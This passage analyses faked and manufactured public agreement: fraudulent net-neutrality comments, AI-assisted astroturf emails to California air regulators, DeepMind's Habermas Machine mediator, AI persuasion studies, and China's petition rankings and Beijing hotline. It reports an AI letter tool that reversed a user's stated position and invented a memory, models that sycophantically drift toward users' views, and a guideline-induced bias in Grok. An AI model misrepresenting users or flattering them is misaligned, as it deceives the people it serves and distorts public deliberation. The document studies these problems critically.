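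Some comments supporting net neutrality were also fraudulent. About 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. These are probably the nearly 8 million identical one-sentence comments that BuzzFeed News traced to addresses from FakeMailGenerator.com. So one student, using invented people, nearly matched the volume of a $4.2 million campaign that used stolen identities.

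The penalties fell on the companies that supplied the fake comments. In 2021, three of them agreed to pay a total of more than $4.4 million. Fluent had supplied about 4.8 million fake comments, React2Media 329,000 and Opt-Intelligence over 250,000, according to SecureWorld. Fluent's share was $3.7 million, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office noted in a later case against the company. In 2023, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

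Fluent paid about 77 cents in penalties per fake comment. The 2023 group paid about 16 cents, based on figures in The Independent, which attributes 1.5 million fabricated responses each to LCX and Lead ID and over 840,000 to Ifficient. The penalties totaled about $5 million, slightly more than the cost of the campaign. That would deter a company that expected to be caught every time, but not necessarily one that expected to be caught one time in three. The penalties also came years after the repeal.

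### How the fraud came to light

In November 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao grouped the comments by similarity and found that 1.3 million were versions of a single template. Many shared the same grammatical mistake, "a exploitation of the open Internet".

BuzzFeed News later compared commenters' email addresses with lists from known data breaches. In a batch of 1.9 million comments from Media Bridge, 94% of the addresses had appeared in one breach. For other large uploaders, the overlap with that breach never exceeded 50%. Media Bridge replied that a high match rate suggests the people are real, since most Americans' details have leaked at some point. That might explain a high overlap with breaches in general, but it doesn't explain why Media Bridge's commenters were so concentrated in a single breach, or why its comments reproduced oddities in the leaked file, such as a Luke Skywalker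 living in Marietta, Georgia.

People also reported that they hadn't written comments filed under their names. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, found his name on a comment against net neutrality. Sarah Reeves of Oregon found one in the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before the date on it. The New York Attorney General set up a website where people could search for their names and report misuse (Pullen, 2017).

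The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021) that investigators detected this fraud because it was relatively crude, and that AI could produce convincing comments. A language model can write a million comments with few phrases in common, which would make Kao's method much less useful. People such as Senator Merkley could still say that they didn't write the comments filed under their names, so asking them should remain a good test for longer, if enough of them answer.

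### What the fake comments achieved

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines. It had adopted them by the same margin, also along party lines, even though the conservative group American Commitment had claimed a "landslide" in the comments that time. The commissioners' parties seem to explain both votes well enough without the comment totals. The Attorney General's report concluded that many of the industry's comments provided "cover" for the repeal, which is a weaker claim than that they caused it, since a commissioner can point to millions of supporters after deciding for other reasons.

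*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that alarm about falsely attributed comments is excessive and rests on a misunderstanding of what comment periods are for. This is partly right, because if officials weigh arguments, eight million copies of a weak one shouldn't sway them. But reporters and politicians who see the totals may treat them as a measure of public opinion, whatever the officials do.

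The fake comments also made better evidence harder to see. Kao estimated that 99.7% of the comments that seemed to be neither duplicates nor prewritten favoured keeping net neutrality. That figure is a better guide to what people wanted than the total, but it is no substitute for a poll, because people who write to the FCC in their own words are unusual, and the comedian John Oliver had urged his viewers to do so.

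Fraud can also make officials distrust genuine letters. Gary Simrill, then the majority leader of South Carolina's House of Representatives, received a form letter in 2018 that seemed to come from a close friend, who hadn't sent it. Simrill told BuzzFeed News that the campaign had "poisoned the well", because he now wondered whether each email was fake or came from someone who needed help. Campbell's law predicts this kind of damage to communication between the public and officials.

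### Campaigns with AI tools

In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7–5 against rules to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Most agenda items attract only a handful of comments. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it.

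Five replies are too few to show much about 20,000 emails, and the regulator itself called the check inconclusive. Staff had other reasons for suspicion, such as an email that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written. But CiviClick's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that AI hadn't written the letters and that people might have forgotten sending them (*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, 2026). Three people have denied sending emails, but it remains unproven that AI wrote the emails.

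The effect on the vote is uncertain too. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. If some board members voted no because they mistook the emails for public opinion, that mistake could contribute to many premature deaths.

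A smaller campaign followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 emails about a similar rule on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. Staff at the air district recommended a year's delay. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter of the campaign, but the council didn't say what the money was for. Takemura cites a San Francisco Chronicle report in which ten people named as senders of opposing emails in the Bay Area denied sending them. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate two such campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the rules in Southern California.

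A federal case from 2026 offers stronger evidence of impersonation, though nobody has shown that AI was involved. The Labor Department had proposed making it easier to invest retirement savings in private equity and cryptocurrency. Nearly 12,000 supportive comments followed five templates and arrived within a single week. The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch* recounts that Bloomberg's reporters found that some of the named commenters were dead and others denied having commented. The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call* adds that the reporters found no similar pattern among opponents. The department said it considers the substance of comments, not who sent them or how many agree.

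An AI tool can also misrepresent someone who is willing to write. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, a documentary researcher describes a website that offered to help people write to California's Attorney General about a merger of two film studios. The researcher typed a sentence thanking the Attorney General for working to block the merger, but the tool drafted a letter urging him to drop his opposition and included an invented memory of struggling to find work. Users could review the letter before sending it. This single account doesn't show how often the tool did this or how many people sent such a letter unread.

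### What an identity check would cost

The people LCX named as commenters contributed nothing to the comments and did not consent to them. Someone who reads a form letter, agrees with it and sends it is expressing her own opinion in borrowed words. Someone who writes poor English may ask a chatbot to put her objection into clear prose, but the opinion and the facts are still hers. A perfect detector of AI-written text would flag her comment but not a letter that a human wrote and sent under a stolen name.

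Agencies should want more people like her to comment. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to help people affected by a rule and to group comments by the issues they raise, with flags for near-duplicates from one organisation. That seems sensible, as long as officials still read flagged comments for new facts. But help can also inflate the number of comments. Planning Magazine describes a British service that sends a citizen's objection to every housing project under review. The citizen is real, but the number of objections no longer shows how many people have a problem with a particular project.

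Checking identities would remove most impersonation, but it could also silence genuine commenters. Suppose that 1,000 landlords and 3,000 tenants want to comment on a rule about evictions, and that someone adds 5,000 fake comments from landlords. A strict check of official documents removes all the fakes. It also deters 10% of the landlords and 60% of the tenants, some of whom lack the right documents or fear that their landlord will see their names. (These numbers are invented.)

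| | Landlords | Tenants | Tenants' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine comments only | 1,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| With the fakes | 6,000 | 3,000 | 33% |
| After the identity check | 900 | 1,200 | 57% |

The check makes the total more accurate, but it still understates the tenants' side and loses whatever the 1,800 missing tenants would have said. The check has lowered the tenants' reporting rate, much as the longer complaint form did in the earlier model.

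A lighter check would be to email each commenter and ask them to confirm their comment. This would probably have exposed LCX by alerting many of the 1.4 million people whose details the firm had copied. It would work less well against the student, since anyone who controls the invented addresses can automate the confirmations.

An agency could also accept and read every comment but include only confirmed ones in any published total. A tenant afraid to give her name could then still report that her landlord cuts off the heating before each eviction. Officials would have to verify such a claim before relying on it, because people can invent hardships as well as names. The same arrangement might suit an AI developer that invites comments on a draft value specification, though all the campaigns described here targeted governments.

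## Agreement produced by an AI mediator

The net neutrality campaigns faked agreement by attaching people's names to opinions they had never given. The "Habermas Machine", a system of language models that helps groups find common ground, is a harder case because the people in its experiments were real and apparently meant what they said. Less disagreement is therefore the system's goal, not just a sign that something else has gone well.

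The system comes mainly from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK. The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

### How the machine works

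Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another, and they knew that an algorithm was writing the group's statements. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
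3. A smaller model, the reward model, predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The machine repeated the process to produce several winners.
5. Participants ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule chose one.
6. Participants privately criticised the chosen statement. The machine wrote new statements that took the criticisms into account, and participants ranked those too.

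The Polis rule in Anthropic's experiment selected from statements that participants had written, whereas this machine writes new ones and searches for those that people will endorse. Every statement that participants saw had already beaten 15 others in a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this election contributed most to the high endorsement. So the machine optimises heavily for endorsement.

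### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. The human mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine had a modest lead over amateurs, and the study didn't include professional mediators.

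In the three main experiments, 1,692 participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it. To check this, the researchers had 245 other people write critiques, then compared statements the machine had written with and without access to those critiques. Participants ranked the statements written with access higher, so the critiques did improve the text in their view.

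The researchers measured division by asking people, before and after the whole session, whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". A group's agreement score is the absolute difference between the percentages who agree and disagree. A five-person group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. One person moving from the minority to the majority raises a group's score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move in one of every five groups and no change in the rest. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

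Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place opinions and the mediator's statements on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minority members made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their opinions had 29% of the weight in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones, which is more than their share of the group. But people's own views moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

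Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test a more representative group, the researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine issues in three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. Agreement within groups rose again, and on five issues there was some evidence that opinion across the groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

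### What could explain the rise

The most favourable explanation is that people came to understand one another better. They could have done so just by reading each other's opinions, so the researchers had 372 people read and rate their group's opinions without seeing any group statement. Agreement didn't change, so the statements had an effect that the opinions alone did not. This effect may not be specific to AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

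But the statements could also have worked by being vague, by making people conform, or by being persuasive.

Ordinary social pressure was weak because participants wrote in private, and in surveys they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view (Tessler et al., 2026). However, a text presented as the group's opinion shows each member where the group stands, and people may go along with that without feeling pushed. They may even conform to a machine. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), people talked with one AI agent that tried to persuade them and another that was presented as a fellow listener. They changed their attitudes more when the second agent was persuaded.

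Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more majority-leaning statements moved further towards the majority, and found no relationship. This makes it unlikely that people just gave in to repetition, but they could still have deferred to the winning statement. A similar check in the citizens' assembly found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction opinion moved. That is some evidence against political bias in the model, but it doesn't rule out persuasion, because a well-written compromise can persuade both sides without leaning towards either.

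Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. Researchers could show people the same statement but label it "your group's opinion" for only some of them. If the label increased convergence, conformity would be part of the explanation. Researchers could also give groups a statement based on a different group's opinions. If that statement produced as much convergence, the effect would have little to do with members understanding each other.

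### Agreement through vagueness

Suppose six residents and four bar owners disagree about a night-time noise rule: the residents want bars to close at 11 p.m. and the owners want 2 a.m. A mediator asks all ten whether the council should limit noise from bars at night. The owners say no because they assume this means closing at 11. The mediator then drafts a statement that bars should close "at a reasonable hour that respects both sleep and livelihoods", and everyone endorses it. When the mediator repeats the original question, the owners say yes because a limit now sounds reasonable to them.

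| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The council should limit noise from bars at night | 6 agree, 4 disagree (score 20) | 10 agree (score 100) |
| Bars should close at 11 p.m. | 6 agree, 4 disagree (score 20) | 6 agree, 4 disagree (score 20) |

The agreement score on the first question rises from 20 to 100, but nobody has changed their mind about when bars should close. On Friday a bar is still open at half past one, and the residents are as angry as before.

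In the actual experiments, people rated the same position before and after, so a vague group statement couldn't raise the score just by being easier to accept than the original position. But it could still raise the score the way it does here if the position itself was loose. The assembly's position on prisons seems loose enough, since someone who wants shorter sentences and someone who wants more police to deter crime could both agree that the country should try to have fewer prisoners.

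Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators, which is evidence that vagueness wasn't the main factor in the agreement. Vagueness is probably a greater danger in large groups, where fewer specific proposals will suit everyone. Tessler and colleagues warn in 2026 that optimising for endorsement in such groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest finding common ground at "tables" of ten people, then among clusters of tables, so that participants can inspect the statements at each level. Anyone who checked could then see more easily where a detail such as a closing hour had been dropped.

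Vague agreement can do harm if others rely on it. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), a paper on a forerunner of the machine, warns that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions it doesn't support. For example, a council that wanted to close bars at 11 could cite the bar owners' endorsement of a vague statement as support for the closing time, even if the owners opposed it.

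### Later tests of summaries and mediators

Ordinary language models seem to represent minority views less well than the Habermas Machine does. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising 3,000 opinions about ten public questions, and found that they tended to under-represent minority views. The Habermas Machine may do better because it gives each participant an equal vote and a chance to object. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the summaries were scored by a small model trained on 3,600 human judgements, and its scores correlated with people's own at only about 0.48.

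People in a minority may not feel heard even when a system passes on their views. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. In one condition, an AI system reworded the junior's private messages and mixed them with its own counterarguments to hide who had written what. Participation rose, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages they thought the AI had written, which left the juniors feeling ignored. So the 36% weight that minority opinions had in the revised statements doesn't show that the people who held them felt represented.

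In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI guide before discussing it with their group. Over the whole process, their opinions moved about as much as those of the control group (0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale). But participants with the AI guide moved more before the discussion, by 0.42 points compared with 0.24, which measuring opinions only at the start and end would not have shown. The paper acknowledges that this early movement could reflect careful thought or steering by the AI.

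*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, endorsement among participants will overstate the public's support for the result.

### Agreement won by a persuasive system

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Newer models are far more capable and are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with members of the public. On UK policy questions, the AI systems moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Of those who initially opposed the position being argued for,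 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI systems' advantage appears to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of factual claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

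Endorsement is weaker evidence when a capable system has helped to produce it. If a chatbot argued for a developer's draft value specification and then asked users whether they approved, approval might be high mainly because the chatbot had argued at length. The users would be sincere, and a check of their identities would find nothing wrong.

The Habermas Machine is less worrying because it has no position to defend and its statements, at about 126 words, leave little room to overwhelm people with claims. A mediator that also coached each participant in a long private conversation would have much more room to do so. Tessler and colleagues (2026) discuss such coaching as a way to help people express themselves, and acknowledge the added risk of manipulation.

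Whoever writes a mediator's instructions could also bias the result. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found a pro-life bias in the contextual claims that the chatbot Grok generated, and traced it to a single guideline. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Group members would struggle to detect such a bias, because each sees only a few statements.

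Nobody knows how long agreement from the Habermas Machine lasts, because its developers measured opinions immediately after the session. In the persuasion study, the effect of talking to an AI system shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, which gives some reason to doubt that the agreement would last. If the eight-point rise in agreement shrank by the same proportion, about one point would be left. The agreement might last longer than that, since participants wrote their own opinions and criticisms instead of only hearing an argument.

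Researchers also don't know whether the agreement changes what people do. Persuasion can affect conduct briefly. People who had talked to an AI system gave more of a £1 bonus to charity than those who had talked to a canvasser, but the effect had disappeared when they made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Tessler and colleagues (2026) list further open questions, including whether people would take part in good faith if a real policy depended on the outcome. For example, a bar owner who understood the system might claim to want a 4 a.m. closing time to get 2 a.m.

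### Whether agreement is worth having

Deliberative democrats value agreement because of how people reach it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that legitimate decisions require free and equal citizens to justify their views to one another, and that good deliberation transforms disagreement rather than suppressing it. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* draws similar conditions from Habermas, including that participants can question claims, ask for reasons and challenge how others frame the issue. People using the AI mediator could criticise a draft, but they couldn't ask each other questions. By this standard, their agreement has some value, but less than if they had debated the issue with each other.

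The AI mediator is designed to produce agreement, which Habermas may not have wanted from deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who reads him as denying that deliberation should aim at consensus.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further, arguing that conflict is a permanent part of democratic life and that every consensus excludes somebody. On this view, known as agonism, politics should turn enemies into adversaries, who keep opposing each other but accept each other's right to do so. An agonist could ask whose objections disappeared as more groups became unanimous.

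There is some evidence that AI can improve conversations between political opponents without bringing them into agreement. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Their positions on policy didn't change. Leibo and colleagues, who think societies hold together by managing disagreement, could reasonably call this a success, but the Habermas Machine's agreement score would show no improvement.

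Some recent work on alignment also asks models to make disagreement visible. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, want a model to admit the limits of its views, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for good reasons. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view and did poorly at revising their positions on principle. The researchers acknowledge that somebody has to decide which reasons count as principled. They are mostly concerned with models flattering individual users, but a mediator can smooth over a conflict within a group in much the same way. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, accepts that AI systems have to compress people's views, provided that the systems record dissent and those affected can challenge the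 result.

Tessler and colleagues suggest in 2026 that a mediator could report what a group agrees and disagrees on, which would meet much of this demand. In the noise dispute, it might say that everyone wants music turned down after 11, but that six people want bars to close then and four want them open until 2. Both deliberative democrats and agonists could welcome such a statement. But it might well get less endorsement than the vague one because, as Enríquez and colleagues point out, users may prefer agreement to productive disagreement. A machine that selects statements by predicted endorsement would then tend to discard it, so its developers would also have to reward something else, such as whether a reader can tell from the statement what remains in dispute.

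How much agreement to seek depends on the problem. Neighbours can disagree about national pride for decades without needing a joint statement. But the council has to set a closing time for the bars, and it can choose more sensibly if it knows that four of the ten people would be unhappy with an 11 o'clock closing.

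## Complaint rates and China's petition rankings

A council could set a closing time for bars and count the complaints instead of asking residents and bar owners what they think of it. China's central government has judged local officials in much this way. From 2005 it ranked regions by how many residents took grievances to higher authorities, and some local officials kept the numbers down by locking up petitioners. This evidence concerns human officials, not AI systems.

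### Why people petition

Chinese citizens and organisations can take a grievance to a *xinfang* ("letters and visits") office. These offices date from the 1950s and exist throughout the bureaucracy, including in courts, police forces and Party committees. They have little power of their own and usually just refer petitions to other agencies, according to the law professor Carl Minzner in *China's Citizen Complaint System* (2010), the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's record of a discussion in Washington. Offices at county level and above received about 11.5 million petitions in 2003, roughly twice the number of cases the courts handled.

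Many petitioners have a dispute with the officials who run their town. Dui Hua, a human rights organisation, explains that they often skip the local offices and travel to the provincial capital or Beijing, where they expect officials to be less corrupt and more sympathetic. Complaining locally can backfire, and some petitioners in Human Rights Watch's *Abuses against Petitioners at the Local Level* recall that an office sent their complaint to the official they had accused. The courts often disappoint people too. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese Petitioning System Offers a Dysfunctional Alternative to the Rule of Law* (2004) cites a survey of petitioners in Beijing, two thirds of whom had already sued. Only half of those lawsuits had succeeded, and people who had won told Human Rights Watch that nobody enforced the judgment.

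In 2004 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked 632 petitioners what they had first petitioned about, allowing several answers. Human Rights Watch reports that 84.5% named corruption, 73.2% land seizures, 69.6% excessive force in collecting fees and taxes, 67.5% election fraud, and 56.2% the beating or arrest of activists. These figures describe people who persisted with a petition, so they don't show how common each problem was in the population.

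Petitions very rarely bring a remedy. Minzner cites a study by Yu Jianrong, a scholar at the same academy, who found that officials addressed fewer than 0.2% of individual petitions. The exact figure is uncertain. If it came from the 632 people in the survey, it represents about one person. A survey of people who are still petitioning also misses anyone who got what they wanted and went home. Even so, petitioning would not look like a reliable way to solve a problem unless the true rate were many times higher.

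Groups sometimes do better. In 2006, 70 migrant workers in Anhui province surrounded the provincial Party headquarters after a court denied them back wages. The next day, Party leaders arranged compensation that technically violated the court's decision. Minzner thinks such successes encourage people to turn legal disputes into protests, because officials care so much about crowds.

### The ranking

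Officials cared how many people petitioned because their careers depended on it. According to Caixin's *Papering over the Cracks* (2013), the petition ranking began in 2005 and punished regions that sent many petitioners to Beijing. Shine's *Make your plea* adds that the national petition bureau originally planned only to criticise officials who neglected complaints, but the plan turned into a public ranking that counted in each region's annual assessment.

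Provinces also set their own penalties. Minzner reports that local officials in Anhui received a warning if a group of 20 or more went to Beijing or 50 or more went to the provincial capital. They faced suspension if 30 or more went to Beijing or more than 100 went to the provincial capital. An official could therefore avoid a warning over a group of 20 bound for Beijing by stopping one of them.

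The ranking was supposed to make local officials solve problems before people felt they had to travel to petition. But Yao Wenhui, a newspaper columnist whose article Dui Hua translated, argues that superiors ended up judging officials by how many *petitioners* they "resolved", so officials could gain as much by hiding a problem as by solving it.

### How officials kept the numbers down

Officials found ways to lower all three quantities in the earlier complaint model: grievances, the reporting rate and the share recorded.

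The best-known method was to catch petitioners in the capital. In April 2012, eleven people from Henan province travelled to Beijing to present their grievances. Shine reports that captors confined six of them and forced four others to return home. Such unofficial detention sites, often shabby hostels, are known as "black jails". Ten of the people responsible for the illegal detentions later went to prison, so at least some authorities punished the practice while the ranking that encouraged it was still in place.

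Officials also used formal detention. Tang Hui, from Hunan, petitioned for justice for her daughter, whom men had raped and forced into prostitution when she was 11. Tang also accused the local police of falsifying evidence to get some of the offenders shorter sentences. Her home city, Yongzhou, had warned its counties and villages that they would lose assessment points if complaints reached the city or Beijing. In August 2012 the authorities ordered her to spend 18 months in a labour camp, but released her eight days later under media pressure. The village government had reportedly spent millions of yuan fighting her. The manager in the earlier model suppressed complaints because it was cheap. Suppressing Tang's complaint was expensive, but local officials may have persisted partly because settling it would have exposed the police.

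Officials also targeted petitioners' families. Pei, a woman from Liaoning province who was trying to stop her family's eviction, told Human Rights Watch that officials had threatened to fire her brother unless she dropped her appeals. Officials could also pay people to stop. Minzner cites research on courts in southern China that used their own budgets to pay petitioners to get off the streets, without deciding their cases.

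Complaints could also go unrecorded. A farmer near Beijing told Human Rights Watch that thugs had threatened his fellow villagers for complaining about a land sale, and that the police had refused to register a complaint about the threats. Deleting a registered complaint would also lower the count.

| Method | Documented case | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Four Henan petitioners forced to return home | Lowers the reporting rate |
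| Detention | Six Henan petitioners confined; Tang Hui sent to a labour camp | Lowers the reporting rate and creates new grievances |
| Pressure on relatives | Threat to fire Pei's brother | Lowers the reporting rate |
| Payment | Courts in southern China | Lowers the reporting rate, or removes the grievance if the payment is a fair remedy |
| Refusal to register | Police near Beijing | Lowers the share recorded |

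The payments are the hardest to classify. The Anhui workers wanted their wages, so compensation dealt with at least part of their grievance. A woman who wants the police to investigate her son's death in custody still has her grievance after a court pays her to go home. Both cases would appear as successes in a count of petitions.

Suppressing complaints can also create new grievances. Human Rights Watch found that each abuse gave petitioners a reason for a new petition, until later injustices almost obscured the original one for a few of them. Suppose there are 1,000 grievances, and officials cut the reporting rate from 0.5 to 0.3 by methods that create 200 new ones. With 90% of complaints recorded, the count falls from 450 to 1,200 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 324. Officials would get credit for a 28% fall in complaints although grievances had risen by 20%.

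The ranking can't explain all of the violence against petitioners. Human Rights Watch interviewed petitioners in 2005, the year the ranking began, and several described violence from years earlier. A village official accused of stealing land has reasons to silence his accuser even without a ranking. The ranking also gave officials who had done nothing wrong a reason to silence petitioners, since they would lose points if a petitioner reached Beijing.

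### The reversal of 2013

The national petition bureau stopped compiling its monthly ranking after a new leadership took office in March 2013. According to the South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted*, it did so under orders, and critics had blamed the ranking for abuse and illegal detention. In November, the Beijing News reported that China planned to scrap the nationwide system. Officials said only that the aim was to "straighten out various issues", Caixin noted. Duan Feng, deputy director of a petition office in a western province, said he no longer had to worry about the figures and could concentrate on handling complaints instead of stemming them.

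Some provinces and cities reportedly followed the bureau's example, but Dui Hua saw no coordinated effort to end rankings at every level. In May 2013 Hefei, the capital of Anhui, announced a new ranking. Starting in June, it would rank its counties and districts every month by mass petitions at the provincial capital and by what officials call "abnormal" petitioning. Leaders of the two areas with the highest numbers would be "invited to tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary meeting. After two months in a row at the top, they would have to see the city's Party secretary, and after three they could lose their posts.

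The Party secretary, Wu Cunrong, said the ranking would push officials to solve problems locally, which was also the original purpose of the national one. He may have meant it, but Hefei was repeating the arrangement that had failed nationally. Yao doubted that abolishing every ranking would be enough, because local governments would still see petitions to Beijing as exposing them.

### Why the later fall is hard to read

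Petitions fell by a quarter between 2013 and 2016, according to official figures in the South China Morning Post's *Fewer Chinese citizens filing petitions against authorities*. The petition bureau published the percentage but not the number of cases.

Part of the fall could be real progress. Jilin, Yunnan and Shaanxi provinces sent inspection teams to settle disputes before people took them to higher offices. Shanghai, Shandong and Guangdong instead sent petitions about court cases back to the courts. That may be where they belong, but many people petition because they distrust the courts. The petition offices' count would have fallen by the same amount if they had sent a quarter of their cases to the courts and solved none of the rest.

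The government also made it easier to petition online, partly to keep people from travelling to Beijing. Online petitions made up about 40% of the total. A petition filed online counts toward the total but not toward visits to the capital, so visits could fall simply because petitioning online is more convenient.

Meanwhile, helping petitioners had become riskier. In 2015 the authorities detained, arrested or questioned about 300 rights lawyers and activists. A few, all of whom had helped with petition cases, were later convicted of subversion. Some people with grievances may have given up because nobody dared to represent them.

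The count was also incomplete. Liu Xiaoyuan, a former rights lawyer, pointed out that it covered only the petition bureaus, and that people who lose hope in those often turn to other departments. The Party's anti-corruption body said it alone had received 1.9 million petitions and complaints in 2013. The government doesn't publish a combined total for all departments, so the fall of a quarter is weak evidence of how many people had a grievance in 2016. An independent survey of grievances would be much more informative.

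### A hotline that scores the answers

In January 2019 Beijing began a reform called *jiesu jiban*, or "swift response to public complaints", based on its 12345 telephone hotline. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) describes three measures of performance: the response, resolution and satisfaction rates. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recommends Beijing's experience to smaller Chinese cities and cities abroad.

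In *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*, Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer trace one call through the system. A man they call Mr Wang reported rubbish outside a factory. Within ten minutes the local town had accepted the case, and the next day officials inspected the site and village workers cleared it. An official phoned Mr Wang, who said he was satisfied. Hotline staff then phoned to ask him whether the department had contacted him, whether the problem was solved and how satisfied he was.

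The system rewards officials very differently from the petition ranking, under which every new complaint hurt. Suppose that a district has 100 requests and satisfies 90 of the callers. If 20 more people report rubbish and the district satisfies all of them, its satisfaction rate rises from 90% to about 92%. If the 20 instead object to the demolition of their homes and none is satisfied, the rate falls to 75%. The district now has a reason to welcome complaints it can solve, but it still has a reason to wish that people with the most difficult ones wouldn't call. (These numbers are invented.)

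### What improved

*From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) compares complaint handling in Beijing before and after the reform. In 2017 a resident spent more than two weeks reporting a blocked storm drain while two agencies each insisted it was the other's job. The agencies cleared the drain only after her story spread on social media. One local official told the researchers that before the reform, "the best way was to prove it wasn't your job".

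Under the new system, an AI program reads each complaint and names one office as the lead. If a case involves several agencies, a delay lowers all their scores. According to city figures, agencies jointly resolved 42% of such cases in 2017 and 78% in 2022, while the average time to resolve a complaint fell from over 20 days to under five. In one meeting, the director of a street office, the lowest level of city government, put a delayed case on a screen and publicly pressed the head of a more powerful bureau to act. Another official said this would have been "unthinkable" before.

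Li and colleagues had unusually close access, with 42 interviews and over 60 hours of observation. But they worked as insiders, had no comparison city, and relied on figures from the government whose performance those figures measure. The changes in how agencies dealt with one another seem well supported, though it is less clear how many problems stayed solved.

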